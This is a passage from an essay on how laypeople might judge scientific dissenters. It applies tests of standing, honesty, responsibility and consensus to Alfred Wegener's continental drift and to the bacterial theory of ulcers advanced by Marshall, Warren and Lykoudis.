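Unlike Semmelweis, Alfred Wegener (1880–1930), a German meteorologist, published promptly and at length, but he had no training in the subject. In January 1912 he told the Geological Association in Frankfurt that the continents had once formed a single landmass and since moved thousands of kilometres apart. Most geologists then thought that land could rise or sink but not move sideways. They argued about his theory, which became known as continental drift, until the 1960s, when they accepted that continents move as part of plate tectonics, the theory that the Earth's outer shell consists of large, slowly moving plates.

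### The theory and the evidence

In *Die Entstehung der Kontinente und Ozeane* (*The Origin of Continents and Oceans*), Wegener (1922) recalled that the idea came to him from a world map in 1910 and that he put it aside as improbable. In autumn 1911 he happened on a survey of fossils which suggested that land had once connected Brazil and Africa. He had been reading geology seriously for about four months when he gave the Frankfurt talk. He published two articles in 1912 and a 94-page book in 1915, which he wrote on sick leave from the war. He rewrote the book for new editions in 1920, 1922 and 1929.

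Geologists already knew that related fossils turned up on distant continents. They usually explained this by land bridges, large stretches of land that had linked the continents and later sunk beneath the oceans. Wegener replied that such a bridge could not sink, because continents consist of lighter rock than the ocean floor. He held that they float in the denser material below as ice floats in water, in slabs about 100 km thick with only about 5 km above the surface of that material. Many geologists accepted this kind of flotation, called isostasy. Scandinavia, for instance, had sunk by about 250 m under the ice sheets of the last ice age and was still rising by about a metre a century. If the land between Brazil and Africa had not sunk, Wegener argued, the two must have moved apart.

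The coastlines of South America and Africa fitted Wegener's theory. South of the bend at Cape São Roque, every projection on the Brazilian side has a bay of the same shape opposite it in Africa, and the sizes agree when measured on a globe. Wegener treated the shallow offshore shelves as part of the continents, so he matched their outer edges as well as the present coastlines.

Wegener relied on specialists for the fossil evidence, and tabulated the views of 20 of them on which continents had once been connected by land. The second edition of *Die Entstehung der Kontinente und Ozeane* (Wegener, 1920) also reported maps of the world's earthworms, which can hardly ever cross a sea, that the zoologist Wilhelm Michaelsen had given him. One group lives in an unbroken belt from Japan to Portugal and in the eastern United States, but not in the western United States. That is odd if the worms arrived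 from Asia, but makes sense if the Atlantic is young.

Rock formations also seemed to continue across the ocean. The folded mountains of the Cape in South Africa reappear in the hills south of Buenos Aires, and the coal-age folds of western Europe reappear in North America.

His best evidence concerned ancient climates. Rocks about 300 million years old in South America, southern Africa, India and Australia carry the scratches and rubble that ice sheets leave behind. If the continents had always been in their present places, the ice would have covered much of the southern hemisphere and reached into the tropics, while the north had no confirmed trace of it. Wegener's map brings the icy regions together around a South Pole near southern Africa, in an area no larger than the ice sheets of the recent ice ages covered. According to NASA Earth Observatory's *Alfred Wegener (1880-1930)*, this impressed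 even his critics, but the Canadian geologist Arthur Coleman, who wrote a book on ancient ice ages in 1926, found nothing of value in drift.

### Weak forces and a fast Greenland

Wegener never found a force strong enough to move a continent. He suggested that the Earth's rotation pushes floating continents away from the poles, and that the pull of the sun and moon drags them westward. The push from the poles is real but tiny. Wegener quoted the physicists Walter Lambert and Wilhelm Schweydar, who put it at a two-millionth to a three-millionth of a continent's weight, and Paul Epstein, who calculated that it could shift the continents but could raise mountains only 10 to 20 m high. Wegener hoped that a small force acting for millions of years would be enough. He wrote that nobody could yet settle the question of causes, and in the 1929 edition he conceded that "the Newton of drift theory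 has not yet appeared".

He was also wrong about how the continents move. He thought they ploughed through the ocean floor, and that the resistance of the Pacific floor had crumpled the front edge of the Americas into the Andes. In plate tectonics, the continents ride on plates that include ocean floor, so the floor moves too.

His most embarrassing error concerned Greenland. Explorers measured the longitude of the Sabine Island area, in the north-east, in 1823, 1870 and 1907, each time by observing the moon. Johan Peter Koch, who made the last measurement and later crossed Greenland with Wegener, found that each later measurement put the area further west. The measured shift from 1870 to 1907 was 1,190 m, while the estimated errors were about 124 m for each of the first two measurements and 256 m for the third. Koch concluded that error could not explain the shift. Wegener called the result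 a brilliant confirmation of his theory.

| Period | Place | Apparent westward drift |
|---|---|---|
| 1823–1870 | North-east Greenland | 9 m a year |
| 1870–1907 | North-east Greenland | 32 m a year |
| 1870–1932 | North-east Greenland | 10 m a year, or 4 m after a generous allowance for error |
| 1927–1936 | West Greenland | None detectable |
| Modern value | Greenland relative to Europe | About 2 cm a year |

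The figure of 32 m a year was roughly 1,600 times too high. The Danish survey used the same stone pillar and a first-class instrument in both 1927 and 1936. In a remark reprinted in *The Supposed Westward Drift of Greenland* (1939), its director attributed the earlier differences to observational error and wrote that Wegener had overrated the old measurements. But the matter had looked open only a few years before, when *Wegener Theory*, a 1934 newspaper report, described the 1932 measurement by the Norwegian Hans Jelstrup as valuable confirmation of drift.

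Wegener had an independent reason to expect a large figure. He thought that Greenland had broken away from Europe only 50,000 to 100,000 years ago. He put its distance from Bear Island, north of Norway, at 1,070 km, which meant that it had moved 11 to 21 m a year. The break actually happened about 55 million years ago. Dividing his distance by that age gives 1.9 cm a year, close to the modern value. His wrong date and a faulty measurement happened to agree, and an outsider in the 1920s had no way to discover this.

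### Scoring him in 1928

In November 1926 the American Association of Petroleum Geologists held a symposium on continental drift in New York, and in 1928 it published a volume of papers under the symposium's name. By then Wegener's case had been in print for 16 years, the third edition of his book had been available in English for four, and his critics had replied at length. Scientific opinion did not turn in his favor for another thirty years, so 1928 is a good date to apply the tests to him.

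Wegener's standing in geology was poor. His doctorate was in astronomy, and he was known for a textbook on the thermodynamics of the atmosphere and for expeditions to Greenland. That puts him on about the fourth of Anderson's eight steps, for scientists from another field with some relevant skills. According to the US Geological Survey (USGS), most leading geologists regarded him as a mere meteorologist meddling in their subject. He had also failed to get a chair in Germany, and became professor of meteorology and geophysics at Graz in Austria only in 1924. NASA Earth Observatory attributes this to the abuse his theory attracted. If so, anyone who trusted him less for lacking a German chair would have been counting his dissent against him twice.

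*Plate tectonics*, by the historian of science Naomi Oreskes (2011), gives a better account of Wegener's reputation. Scientists widely recognised his work in meteorology and geophysics, and when he died on the Greenland ice in 1930, *Nature* published a full-page obituary that called his death "a great loss to geophysical science". A reader who treated continental drift as a problem in geophysics could have scored him much higher, though he fails on the narrower question of geology.

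Critics accused Wegener of cherry-picking, a charge against his honesty that Anderson takes seriously. INCOIS's *Criticism of Wegener's continental drift*, a set of extracts compiled by an Indian ocean research centre, includes the harshest versions. The British geologist Philip Lake wrote in 1922 that Wegener "is not seeking the truth; he is advocating a cause", and that he was blind to every fact against it. The American palaeontologist Edward Berry said that Wegener had searched the literature selectively and ignored most opposing facts, ending in "a state of auto-intoxication".

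A layperson could check Lake's charge that Wegener ignored every contrary fact, because Wegener's book was on sale and reported several. The 1915 edition had named a growing distance between Europe and North America as the decisive test of the theory. In the preface to the next edition, he wrote that measurements had so far failed to confirm it. In 1922 he reported that the geodesist Andreas Galle had found he had combined the old transatlantic measurements wrongly. He also printed newer values, which differed by only 0.023 seconds of longitude time over 42 years, and admitted that the movement might be too small to detect. Lake had a point about Greenland, though. When Friedrich Burmeister objected that three measurements were too few to trust the error estimates, Wegener agreed in theory and asked for new measurements by wireless, but then said that the criticism went too far. Like many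 scientists, he read doubtful evidence generously when it favoured him, which falls well short of dishonesty.

Wegener scores best on responsibility. He took the theory first to a society of geologists, published it in scientific journals, and got advice from Hans Cloos, a geologist who doubted it. In the prefaces and footnotes of later editions, he named his critics and answered many of them. For example, the Austrian geologist Carl Diener objected in 1915 that pushing North America against Europe would tear Alaska away from Siberia. Wegener replied that this was an illusion created by flat maps, and that on a globe North America mainly swings round a point near Alaska. He also corrected himself. The first two editions relied partly on a claim that continental rock melts at a higher temperature than the rock beneath it, and he dropped it from the third. He distanced himself from cranks too,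 and said one early book on moving continents contained many absurdities.

A few things count against Wegener. He complained that much of the criticism rested on misunderstandings that a little care would have prevented, and he never defended the theory in *Petermanns Mitteilungen*, the geographical journal that had first printed it in full. Between 1917 and 1928 the journal published three long articles against drift and four in favour. Wegener's father-in-law, the climatologist Wladimir Köppen, wrote three of the favourable articles, and his brother Kurt wrote the fourth. Anyone counting supporters should have discounted these, although Köppen had at first advised him against pursuing the subject and accepted the theory only gradually.

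### A verdict that depended on the country

Anderson's last check, agreement among the experts, is the hardest to apply to drift. There were no polls of geologists in 1928, so a reader would have had to go by what prominent ones wrote.

A reviewer in *Nature* wrote in 1922 that Wegener's theory, if substantiated, might change thought as Copernicus had. Alexander du Toit was its leading advocate in South Africa. Reginald Daly, a Canadian at Harvard, persuaded the Carnegie Institution of Washington to pay for du Toit's journey to South America in 1923 to check whether the rocks there matched those of Africa. Du Toit concluded that they did, and published a detailed comparison in 1927. Émile Argand, in Switzerland, used moving continents to explain the Alps and the mountains of Asia. In Britain, Arthur Holmes proposed in 1927 that currents of hot rock beneath the crust carry the continents along,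 which is much nearer the modern view than anything Wegener suggested.

Europeans were also divided over the theory, however. Lake, for example, was British. Wegener wrote in 1920 that many specialists doubted him and that the geologists Diener, Max Semper and Wolfgang Soergel had attacked him fiercely. Semper had responded to the theory in print with an old prayer asking Saint Florian to spare one's own house and set fire to someone else's.

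American opinion was clearly against Wegener. Charles Schuchert (1928), in *The Hypothesis of Continental Displacement*, his contribution to the symposium volume, reported that fitting the Americas to Europe and Africa left mismatches of up to 1,500 miles. He found that the two sides shared no more than 5% of their fossil species, when a single continent should have produced 50% to 75%. He also measured a 600-mile gap between Alaska and Siberia. Wegener had answered that objection in print eight years earlier, but Schuchert does not seem to have simply repeated it, since he gave a specific reconstruction and a distance. These were substantive criticisms from a leading expert on ancient geography, yet the paper ends by accepting that the continents appear to have moved horizontally, by unknown amounts and in unknown directions. Two years earlier Chester Longwell, later a co-author of Schuchert's,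 had written that the general idea promised to solve "certain troublesome enigmas".

In 1928 a large majority of geologists rejected Wegener's own version of the theory, but there was no worldwide consensus on whether continents could move at all. An American who judged by the best-known American geologists would have rejected him. A reader in Johannesburg or Neuchâtel, where the most eminent local geologist supported him, might well have thought him right. Anyone who surveyed opinion in all these countries should have suspended judgement.

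| Check | Score in 1928 |
|---|---|
| Standing | Fail: a respected meteorologist and geophysicist, but with no training or post in geology |
| Honesty | Pass: accused of selecting evidence, but he printed results against himself |
| Responsibility | Pass: full publication, four revised accounts by 1929, named critics answered |
| Consensus | Unclear worldwide; fail for a reader who relied on American geologists |

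A layperson would have wrongly failed Wegener on standing anywhere, and in the United States on the overall verdict too. American opinion soon hardened against continental drift. Fano and Macchia, in *Robustness and The Rejection of Wegener's Continental Drift in the Thirties*, say that geologists, especially in North America, often dismissed its remaining supporters as cranks until the 1950s. Someone scoring Wegener in the United States in 1940 would clearly have had to mark him down on consensus.

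### Why geologists rejected drift

The textbook explanation for why geologists rejected continental drift is that Wegener had no mechanism. The philosophers Erik Weber and Dunja Šešelja defended a careful version of this in 2020. They think geologists resisted mainly because the physics of the day made it implausible that the feeble forces Wegener proposed could push continents through solid ocean floor, rather than because of the evidence. Pellegrini (2022), in *About the Reaction to Styles of Thought on the Continental Drift Debate*, quotes them at length before disagreeing.

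This is a fair reason for rejecting Wegener's own account, but a weaker one for rejecting drift in general. Holmes's currents removed the need for continents to plough through anything, and other geologists had written about currents beneath the crust before him. In the 1960s, geologists accepted plate tectonics as a description of how the plates move while still disputing what drives them. Oreskes also doubts that the missing mechanism explains the rejection. She shows that geologists in the 1920s badly wanted a new theory because the old one, in which a cooling Earth shrinks and wrinkles, had collapsed. In 1921 Daly complained of a "bankruptcy in decent theories of mountain-building".

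Oreskes's explanation of the American response to Wegener emphasises method. *Styles of Thought on the Continental Drift Debate* (Pellegrini 2019) summarises her view that American geologists thought one should work up from observed rocks, while Europeans were readier to start from the laws of physics and chemistry. The American geophysicist Harry Reid, reviewing Wegener in 1922, wrote that science proceeds by comparing observations and taking one short step back to their cause, not by "first guessing at the cause and then deducing the phenomena". Wegener did almost exactly what Reid objected to, asking readers to suppose that the continents had moved and then to see how much became simpler. If Oreskes is right, many Americans were judging his style of argument, so their agreement is weaker evidence about the geology than it seems.

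She finds little sign that his training or nationality led to the theory's rejection. Outsiders could do well in geology, and she thinks being one probably helped Arthur Holmes when he began dating rocks by radioactivity. There was bad feeling towards German scientists after the war, but by the late 1920s people associated drift as much with Holmes and the Irish physicist John Joly as with Wegener. Some critics did resent Wegener as an intruder, as the USGS and NASA accounts say. But du Toit, Argand and Holmes had excellent credentials in geology, and American geologists did not accept the theory from them either. Better standing would probably not have won acceptance for Wegener's theory, just as it did not for Oliver Wendell Holmes's views on childbed fever.

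A third account attributes Americans' rejection of drift to a few powerful people. Newman (1995), in *American Intransigence*, argues that the decisive blow came in 1932, when Schuchert and Bailey Willis of Stanford published coordinated articles against drift in the *Geological Society of America Bulletin*. Historians usually say the New York symposium turned Americans against drift, but Newman thinks the meeting mattered little, because Americans had already discussed drift widely, and that the 1928 book did much more. In his view, a handful of leaders ignored the judgement of foreigners and the rest followed. Krill (2009), in *Not Getting the Drift*, a self-published history by a Norwegian professor of geology, adds that Schuchert, as an editor, refused to publish Holmes's 1927 idea and that his textbooks shaped American opinion from 1915 to the 1960s.

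Krill is a partisan of drift, and no academic publisher vetted his book. But if he and Newman are even partly right, the American majority was a poor guide for a layperson, because its members had not reached their views independently. Foreign geologists were a better source of evidence in that respect, and they disagreed among themselves.

Fano and Macchia use probabilities to argue that the rejection was unreasonable, at least in the 1930s. They estimate that the evidence of ancient climates was 90% likely if drift had happened and 10% likely if it had not, and they give the same figures for the fossils and for the matching rocks. If the three are treated as nearly independent, together they multiply the odds on drift by 729 (9 × 9 × 9). A geologist who began by giving drift one chance in a thousand would then give it about 42%. Fano and Macchia go on to count other evidence, including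 objections.

The answer depends heavily on the inputs. Suppose the same geologist thought sunken land bridges explained the fossils just as well as drift did. The fossils would then no longer be evidence for drift, the factor would fall to 81, and the final figure would be about 7%. Fano and Macchia reply that land bridges were invented to save the theory of fixed continents and that isostasy ruled them out. That is a strong reply, but geologists were still disputing the point at the time. The calculation makes it hard to justify being sure that drift was false, but it does not show that geologists should have believed in drift or whether they should have done more work on it.

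Pellegrini rejects explanations of the dispute that rest on the evidence. He sees a centuries-long contest between people who picture a stable Earth and people who picture a changing one, going back at least to the mapmaker Abraham Ortelius, who suggested in 1596 that America had torn away from Europe and Africa. On his account, drift won around the 1970s, when believers in a mobile Earth came to hold the important university posts. He is right that a theory's correctness does not explain why people came to believe it, and that historians should find out what scientists actually thought. But he has trouble explaining why the change came when it did. Believers in moving continents had argued for decades without persuading most geologists, and opinion shifted soon after new kinds of measurement appeared.

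### How opinion changed

The first of these measurements came from magnetism. When lava cools, its iron-bearing minerals line up with the Earth's magnetic field and keep that direction, so an old rock records roughly where the magnetic pole lay when it formed. Between 1954 and 1960, geophysicists collected these directions from rocks on several continents to test drift. Rocks of the same age implied different pole positions if the continents had stayed in place, but largely agreed if the continents had moved. Unlike the fossil matches, this evidence did not depend on judging resemblance by eye.

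The second came from the ocean floor, which Wegener's generation had known very little about. In the early 1960s the American geologists Harry Hess and Robert Dietz proposed that new floor forms at mid-ocean ridges and spreads away on both sides. The continents would then move with the floor instead of ploughing through it, which removed the old objection. In 1963 Frederick Vine and Drummond Matthews proposed a test. The Earth's magnetic field reverses from time to time, so a spreading floor should carry parallel stripes of normal and reversed magnetism on either side of a ridge. Surveys in the next few years found matching stripes. In 1965 Edward Bullard and colleagues used a computer to fit the Atlantic continents together along their submerged edges and got a close match, where Schuchert had found gaps of hundreds of miles.

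By Krill's dates, the change took about ten years, from new arguments for drift that reached North America in 1959 to full acceptance of moving continents in 1969. That was fast for a field that had resisted the idea for over forty years. Pellegrini points out, however, that several distinguished scientists rejected Hess's theory at a Royal Society symposium in 1964, and that one author wrote as late as 1972 that the continents "have almost certainly not moved with respect to each other". He also cites a 1978 survey of geologists, in which those who accepted the theory knew the literature hardly any better than those who did not. Some converts had presumably relied on colleagues they trusted, much as a layperson would.

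## Stomach ulcers: Barry Marshall, Robin Warren and John Lykoudis

Specialists in gut disease took little more than ten years to accept that bacteria cause most peptic ulcers, whereas geologists took about fifty to accept that continents move. Peptic ulcers are open sores in the lining of the stomach or of the duodenum, the first part of the intestine. Two Australian doctors, Robin Warren (1937–2024) and Barry Marshall (born 1951), made the case for bacteria in the early 1980s and won a Nobel Prize for it in 2005. A Greek general practitioner, John Lykoudis (1910–1980), had reached nearly the same conclusion in 1958 and treated thousands of patients with antibiotics, but the medical association in Athens fined him and he died almost unknown. Because their ideas were so similar, comparing the two cases helps show how much a dissenter's own conduct matters, though the comparison is imperfect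 because Marshall and Warren had instruments that Lykoudis lacked.

### Why doctors blamed acid

The dictum "no acid, no ulcer" dates from 1910, and later research gave doctors good reasons to believe it. *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann, 2021) describes how the American surgeon Lester Dragstedt showed that high acidity alone could cause ulcers. In the 1940s he began treating patients by cutting the nerve that controls acid secretion, and this remained the most reliable treatment until the late 1970s. Drugs that suppress acid, such as cimetidine, followed. The physician Kimball Atwood writes on the blog Science-Based Medicine that neutralising or suppressing acid healed more than 90% of ulcers, compared with about 30% for a placebo.

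But the ulcers usually came back when patients stopped taking the drugs, and healed again when they resumed. Thagard (1997), in *Ulcers and Bacteria I*, adds that nobody knew why some people produced too much acid, although doctors suspected genes and stress. A sceptic could have argued that acid was only keeping open a wound that something else had made. Atwood accepts that the drug results did not rule out a second factor, but thinks the simplest explanation for them was that acid caused ulcers. This is a fair account of what a specialist would have concluded in 1983.

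This defence is weaker for the doctors who dismissed Lykoudis, because the drugs did not exist yet. In the 1950s and 1960s doctors prescribed bed rest, bland food and antacids, or operated, as the cancer surgeon David Gorski explains in another article on Science-Based Medicine. They often had to diagnose ulcers from symptoms and a barium X-ray, which could miss all but severe ulcers.

Doctors also believed the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to live in. If so, any bacteria in a stomach sample must have come from the patient's food or mouth, or from the equipment.

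### How researchers lost interest in bacteria

Berche (2021), in *John Lykoudis, un pionnier oublié*, traces reports of bacteria in stomachs back to 1875. In 1919 the Japanese researchers Katsuya Kasai and Rokuzo Kobayashi passed spiral bacteria from cats with inflamed stomachs to mice, rabbits and guinea pigs, and found that an arsenic drug for syphilis protected the rabbits. Berche says that doctors overlooked this work because they did not follow veterinary research. In 1940 the Americans Stone Freedberg and Louis Barron found spiral bacteria in human stomachs.

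In 1954 the American gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported that he had examined stomach tissue from 1,180 people, a fifth of them healthy, and found no bacteria. His stain was unsuitable for spiral bacteria, as Freedberg and Barron, whom he cited, had warned. Berche instead attributes the negative result to a delay in analysing the samples. In the usual account, which goes back to Warren and Marshall, Palmer's authority ended research on bacteria and ulcers for decades. Philosophers who simulate scientific communities on computers have often used this episode as an example of a wrong result spreading too widely.

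Radomski and colleagues checked how much of this research Palmer could have ended. They searched the PubMed database for English-language papers from 1943 to 1953 on the causes of peptic ulcers and analysed the text of 162. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and only one of those discussed the idea in any detail. Words containing "acid" appeared in 145. The bacterial theory had therefore faded before Palmer published.

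They suggest several reasons for this. Early in the century Edward Rosenow had argued that streptococci from infected teeth and tonsils caused ulcers, and recommended surgery to remove the sources of infection. Other researchers could not reproduce his results, and by 1940 his theory was discredited. Treatments aimed at acid seemed to work. During the Second World War ulcers became very common among soldiers, which drew attention to stress and to a supposed "ulcer personality".

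The search covered only papers in English, most of them American, and software rather than human indexers had labelled 80 of the papers it found, so it may have missed some on bacteria. But the bacterial theory could have been thriving only if the search had missed a great many.

Goldman warned that agreement among experts adds little evidence when they all follow one authority, and on the usual account the whole field had followed Palmer. Radomski and colleagues' finding makes the agreement look more independent. However, most of the 162 papers did not mention bacteria at all. A layperson in the 1960s would have seen almost all specialists looking for other causes, with no easy way to tell how few had tested the bacterial explanation.

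### Lykoudis and his pill

Lykoudis qualified at a military medical school in 1934 and practised in Missolonghi, a small town in western Greece. Berche writes that he suffered from a bleeding ulcer for years, took antibiotics during an attack in 1958, and recovered completely. He concluded that ulcers were an infection, tried different combinations of drugs on his patients, and settled on a pill containing the antibiotic streptomycin, a sulfa drug, two antiseptics that act in the gut, and vitamin A. He patented it in 1961 as Elgaco, a name taken from the Greek for ulcer, gastritis (inflammation of the stomach lining) and colitis (inflammation of the large intestine). By then he had moved to Athens, where patients came to him from all over Greece.

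Lykoudis eventually claimed to have treated 30,000 people with nearly perfect results and no toxicity. His notes on thousands of patients survive, but they do not record what happened to each one. The biographers Atwood quotes nevertheless believe that the treatment worked. They argue that modern knowledge of ulcers makes this plausible, that patients testified to quick recoveries, some of them under oath, and that a few described X-rays showing that their ulcers had healed.

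Only the first of these is a strong reason, and nobody had it in the 1960s. If 30% of ulcers heal on a placebo, about 9,000 of 30,000 ulcer patients would have recovered on a useless pill, more than enough to supply grateful witnesses at a trial. Lykoudis also said that Elgaco worked for colitis, and the later discoveries about ulcers don't support that claim.

Lykoudis tried to get Elgaco approved, but the Greek drug regulator repeatedly refused because he had no controlled trials. Drug companies turned him down for the same reason, and because a mixture of existing antibiotics would be hard to protect from competitors. In 1964 he sent a paper to the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, which rejected it as unsuitable in September 1966. No copy of the paper survives. Also in 1966, he printed a booklet, *The Truth about Gastric and Duodenal Ulcer*, at his own expense.

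On 21 August 1967 Lykoudis wrote to the Minister of Health to propose a test in which professors at a state hospital would treat 100 ulcer patients, 50 in the usual way and 50 with Elgaco. If the professors proved right, he wrote, he would be a laughing stock. The officials refused. In November 1968 a disciplinary committee of the Athens Medical Association fined him 4,000 drachmas for distributing an unapproved medicine and publicising his method to attract patients. He was also indicted in the Greek courts, where former patients spoke up for him. He remained unknown outside Greece until long after his death. In *John Lykoudis*, a short article in *The Lancet*, Rigas, Feretis and Papavassiliou (1999) called him an "unappreciated discoverer" of the cause and treatment of ulcers.

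### Warren's bacteria

In 1979 Warren, a pathologist at the Royal Perth Hospital, noticed spiral bacteria in a stomach sample from a man with gastritis. He had used a silver stain to look for syphilis bacteria, and when he tried it on stomach samples it showed the spiral bacteria clearly, usually in samples with gastritis. In 1981 Marshall, a trainee doctor, joined the gastroenterology department for six months, and its head suggested that he help Warren.

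Marshall and Warren had two advantages over anyone working in the 1950s. By the 1970s hospitals routinely used flexible endoscopes, tubes that doctors pass down the throat to see inside the stomach and take tissue from a living patient. Microbiologists had also recently learned to grow *Campylobacter*, a group of delicate bacteria that looked like the ones Warren had found.

The bacteria Warren had found were very hard to grow. They grow slowly and do best in air with about 5% oxygen, and other microbes from the patient's mouth easily overrun them. Laboratory staff threw away the first 34 cultures when nothing had appeared after 48 hours. They left the 35th in the incubator for five days over Easter 1982, and small transparent colonies appeared. The bacterium was later named *Helicobacter pylori*.

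In 1975 two English doctors, Howard Steer and Duncan Colin-Jones, reported bacteria in stomachs with ulcers but identified them as *Pseudomonas*. According to a teaching case from NSTA, an American association of science teachers, *Pseudomonas* commonly contaminates endoscopes, so most doctors did not take such sightings seriously. Atwood notes that nobody grew any *Helicobacter* species until 1968, when researchers cultured one from mice, and he doubts that anyone could have grown the human species much sooner than Marshall and Warren did. He is probably right, which excuses Lykoudis for failing to produce the germ.

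In the spring of 1982 Marshall and Warren studied 100 patients already due for an endoscopy. Separate departments recorded the ulcers and the bacteria, and nobody saw a patient's full results until the statistician had all the data. All 13 patients with duodenal ulcers had the bacterium. Warren had seen it in roughly half of his earlier samples, and at that rate the odds of finding it in all 13 by chance are about 1 in 8,000. But the bacteria might have moved into tissue that something else had already damaged, as Marshall himself pointed out in 1983. He and Warren wrote in their full report of the study, published in *The Lancet* in 1984, that "cause-and-effect cannot be proved in a study of this kind".

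Marshall and Warren next needed to show that the bacteria could cause disease. Marshall failed to infect pigs, so in mid-1984 he had his stomach checked and then drank a culture of the bacteria, which a technician had scraped from two dishes into beef broth, according to the Lasker Foundation. Within about a week he was vomiting and had foul breath, and tissue samples showed gastritis and the spiral bacteria. He recovered before an ulcer could form. The experiment showed that the bacteria can inflame a healthy stomach, at least in one man, but it could not show that they cause ulcers, which most infected people never get.

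The best evidence came from curing patients. Between 1985 and 1987 Marshall, Warren and colleagues randomly assigned 100 infected patients with duodenal ulcers to take either cimetidine or a bismuth compound that kills the bacterium, together with either an antibiotic or a placebo. After ten weeks the ulcers had healed in 92% of patients who were free of the bacterium and in 61% of those who still had it. Within a year they had returned in 21% of the patients free of the bacterium and 84% of those still infected. Because the trial randomized which drugs patients took, not whether they lost the infection, these two groups might have differed in other ways. Critics also argued that bismuth might heal ulcers without killing the bacterium. In 1993 an Austrian team addressed this objection by using two antibiotics without bismuth. By Thagard's figures, ulcers came back in 85% of patients who took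 only an acid-suppressing drug and in 2% of those who also took antibiotics.

### Whether doctors ostracised Marshall

In the popular version of the story, the medical establishment ridiculed Marshall and refused to listen until he poisoned himself to prove his point. Weintraub (2010), in *The Doctor Who Drank Infectious Broth, Gave Himself an Ulcer*, says that the medical elite "didn't want to hear otherwise". Marshall did not give himself an ulcer, despite the headline. Kao (2000), in *Barry Marshall, MD, and Robin Warren, MD*, published in a journal of medical ethics, also wrongly says that Marshall documented the formation and cure of his own stomach ulcers.

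Atwood argued in a 2004 essay in *Skeptical Inquirer* that this story of ostracism is a myth and that researchers were properly sceptical until there was evidence for the theory, and the dates mostly support him. He has also pointed out that in the same years doctors accepted newly found microbes as the causes of Legionnaires' disease, Lyme disease, toxic shock syndrome and AIDS, so they must have been open to the idea of new infections.

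| Years | Evidence that the bacterium causes ulcers | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1982–83 | A correlation in 100 patients | An Australian gastroenterology meeting rejects Marshall's abstract; *The Lancet* prints letters from Warren and Marshall; microbiologists at a meeting in Brussels take an interest |
| 1984–85 | The full study, and gastritis in Marshall himself | *The Lancet* publishes the study despite negative referees; most gastroenterologists remain doubtful |
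| 1988–89 | The first large treatment trial | Well over 100 papers on the bacterium in print by 1989 |
| 1992–94 | More trials, including the Austrian one | A panel of the US National Institutes of Health recommends antibiotics |

The Australian meeting that turned Marshall down accepted 59 of 67 submissions, but his work appeared in one of the world's leading medical journals that same year. Thagard (1997) explains in *Ulcers and Bacteria II* that the microbiologists had no commitment to the acid theory, and some went home from Brussels and found the bacterium in their own patients. This made gastroenterologists take the bacterium more seriously. Thagard calls the evidence that it caused ulcers "meager" in the mid-1980s, and says that even specialists who found the idea interesting disliked hearing Marshall push it aggressively at conferences. Doctors recommended antibiotics about six years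 after the first large trial, which is not very slow, since it takes at least a year to find out whether an ulcer has come back.

Marshall did face ridicule, though. Martin Blaser, an infectious disease specialist, recalled Marshall's 1983 talk as "the most preposterous thing I'd ever heard" and thought he was a madman. David Forman, a cancer researcher, called the theory crazy and set out to disprove it. Both tested it and changed their minds, and Blaser became a leading expert on the bacterium. Marshall later wrote that people disputed his results "not on the basis of science but because they simply could not be true" (quoted in Neale 2009, *25 Years in Peptic Ulcers*). This fits Blaser's and Forman's accounts of their first reactions, but their decision to test the theory suggests they had not shut him out.

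Doctors in ordinary practice were slower than researchers to accept the antibiotic treatment. Thagard wrote in 1997 that many still prescribed only acid-suppressing drugs, and that some patients had to tell their doctors about the new treatment. By then the acid-suppressing drugs were familiar and made most patients feel better, while the antibiotic treatment could involve taking 15 pills a day and cause nausea and diarrhoea.

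### Scoring both men

The best date for judging Marshall is the end of 1984, when his main study was in print and had drawn responses but the treatment trials had not begun. His experiment on himself does not count because he had not yet published it.

Marshall's standing was unclear, much like Semmelweis's in 1849. He had a medical degree and had begun specialist training in gastroenterology only three years earlier, but his co-author was an experienced pathologist, and they had published twice in *The Lancet*.

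Marshall behaved much better than Semmelweis had at the same stage. He submitted his work to specialists, described how to find and grow the bacterium, and posted live samples to a microbiologist in England so that others could check his claims. He also stated the main weakness of his study in print. But his manner could have led a layperson to distrust him. Walter Peterson, a sceptic, told Neale that Marshall "came across as a zealot, as opposed to a scientist" and that he called his opponents the "Acid Mafia". Anderson thinks less of a scientist who falsely accuses others of dishonesty, and a nickname that hints at a conspiracy comes close to such an accusation. But one nickname is thin evidence, and Peterson later became a good friend of Marshall's.

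Lykoudis is assessed as of 1967, when he asked for the trial. He had a relevant degree and long experience of treating patients, but no research post and no scientific papers, so he fails on standing. His honesty is unclear. He had a serious conflict of interest, because he stood to profit from a pill that he said almost never failed, but one witness testified that he treated many poor patients free of charge.

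Lykoudis's score for responsibility is the most debatable. He had submitted a paper to a major journal and could have shown the rejection, the kind of proof Anderson asks of people who say journals are suppressing their work. But as far as the record shows, he submitted only that one paper in nine years, and he kept no usable record of his results. When regulators asked which germ was responsible, he named several known bacteria in turn without making a good case for any. He also sold the treatment to the public before he had convinced any experts.

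Lykoudis's request for a trial counts strongly in his favour because it put his reputation in his opponents' hands. However, he made it in a letter to a minister, and much of what historians know about him comes from papers his family released later. A layperson in 1967 would probably not have heard of the request, so Lykoudis fails the tests when judged on what the public could see.

| Check | Lykoudis in 1967 | Marshall at the end of 1984 |
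|---|---|---|
| Standing | Fail: a general practitioner with no research record | Unclear: a trainee, but with a senior co-author and work in a leading journal |
| Honesty | Unclear: sold the pill he was promoting and claimed near-perfect results | Pass: stated the limits of his own evidence |
| Responsibility | Fail: no recorded outcomes and no scientific papers, despite one rejected manuscript | Pass: published his methods, shared samples and invited checks |
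| Consensus | Fail: specialists disagreed about the cause of ulcers, but very few suspected bacteria | Fail: most gastroenterologists blamed acid |

Marshall and Lykoudis were both right about the cause of ulcers, and a layperson who followed Anderson's rules would have believed neither. Consensus was the only test Marshall clearly failed, and the layperson would have been wrong about him for about ten years. The American panel of 1994 was the sort of body that Anderson tells laypeople to look for. It had 14 members, none of them known for taking a side, and it heard 22 speakers, including sceptics. Anyone who waited for its report would have changed their mind along with the profession. But no such report came for Lykoudis in his lifetime, because nobody was collecting the evidence it would have needed.

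### Whether Greece should have run the trial

The neurologist Steven Novella, in comments that Gorski quotes, says that nobody should fault the Greek doctors for failing to predict the future. He calls Lykoudis's behaviour "indistinguishable from the myriad quacks and charlatans" of his time and ours. He asks whether Lykoudis ran controlled trials or looked for a microbiologist to help him find the germ, or simply expected people to take his word for it.

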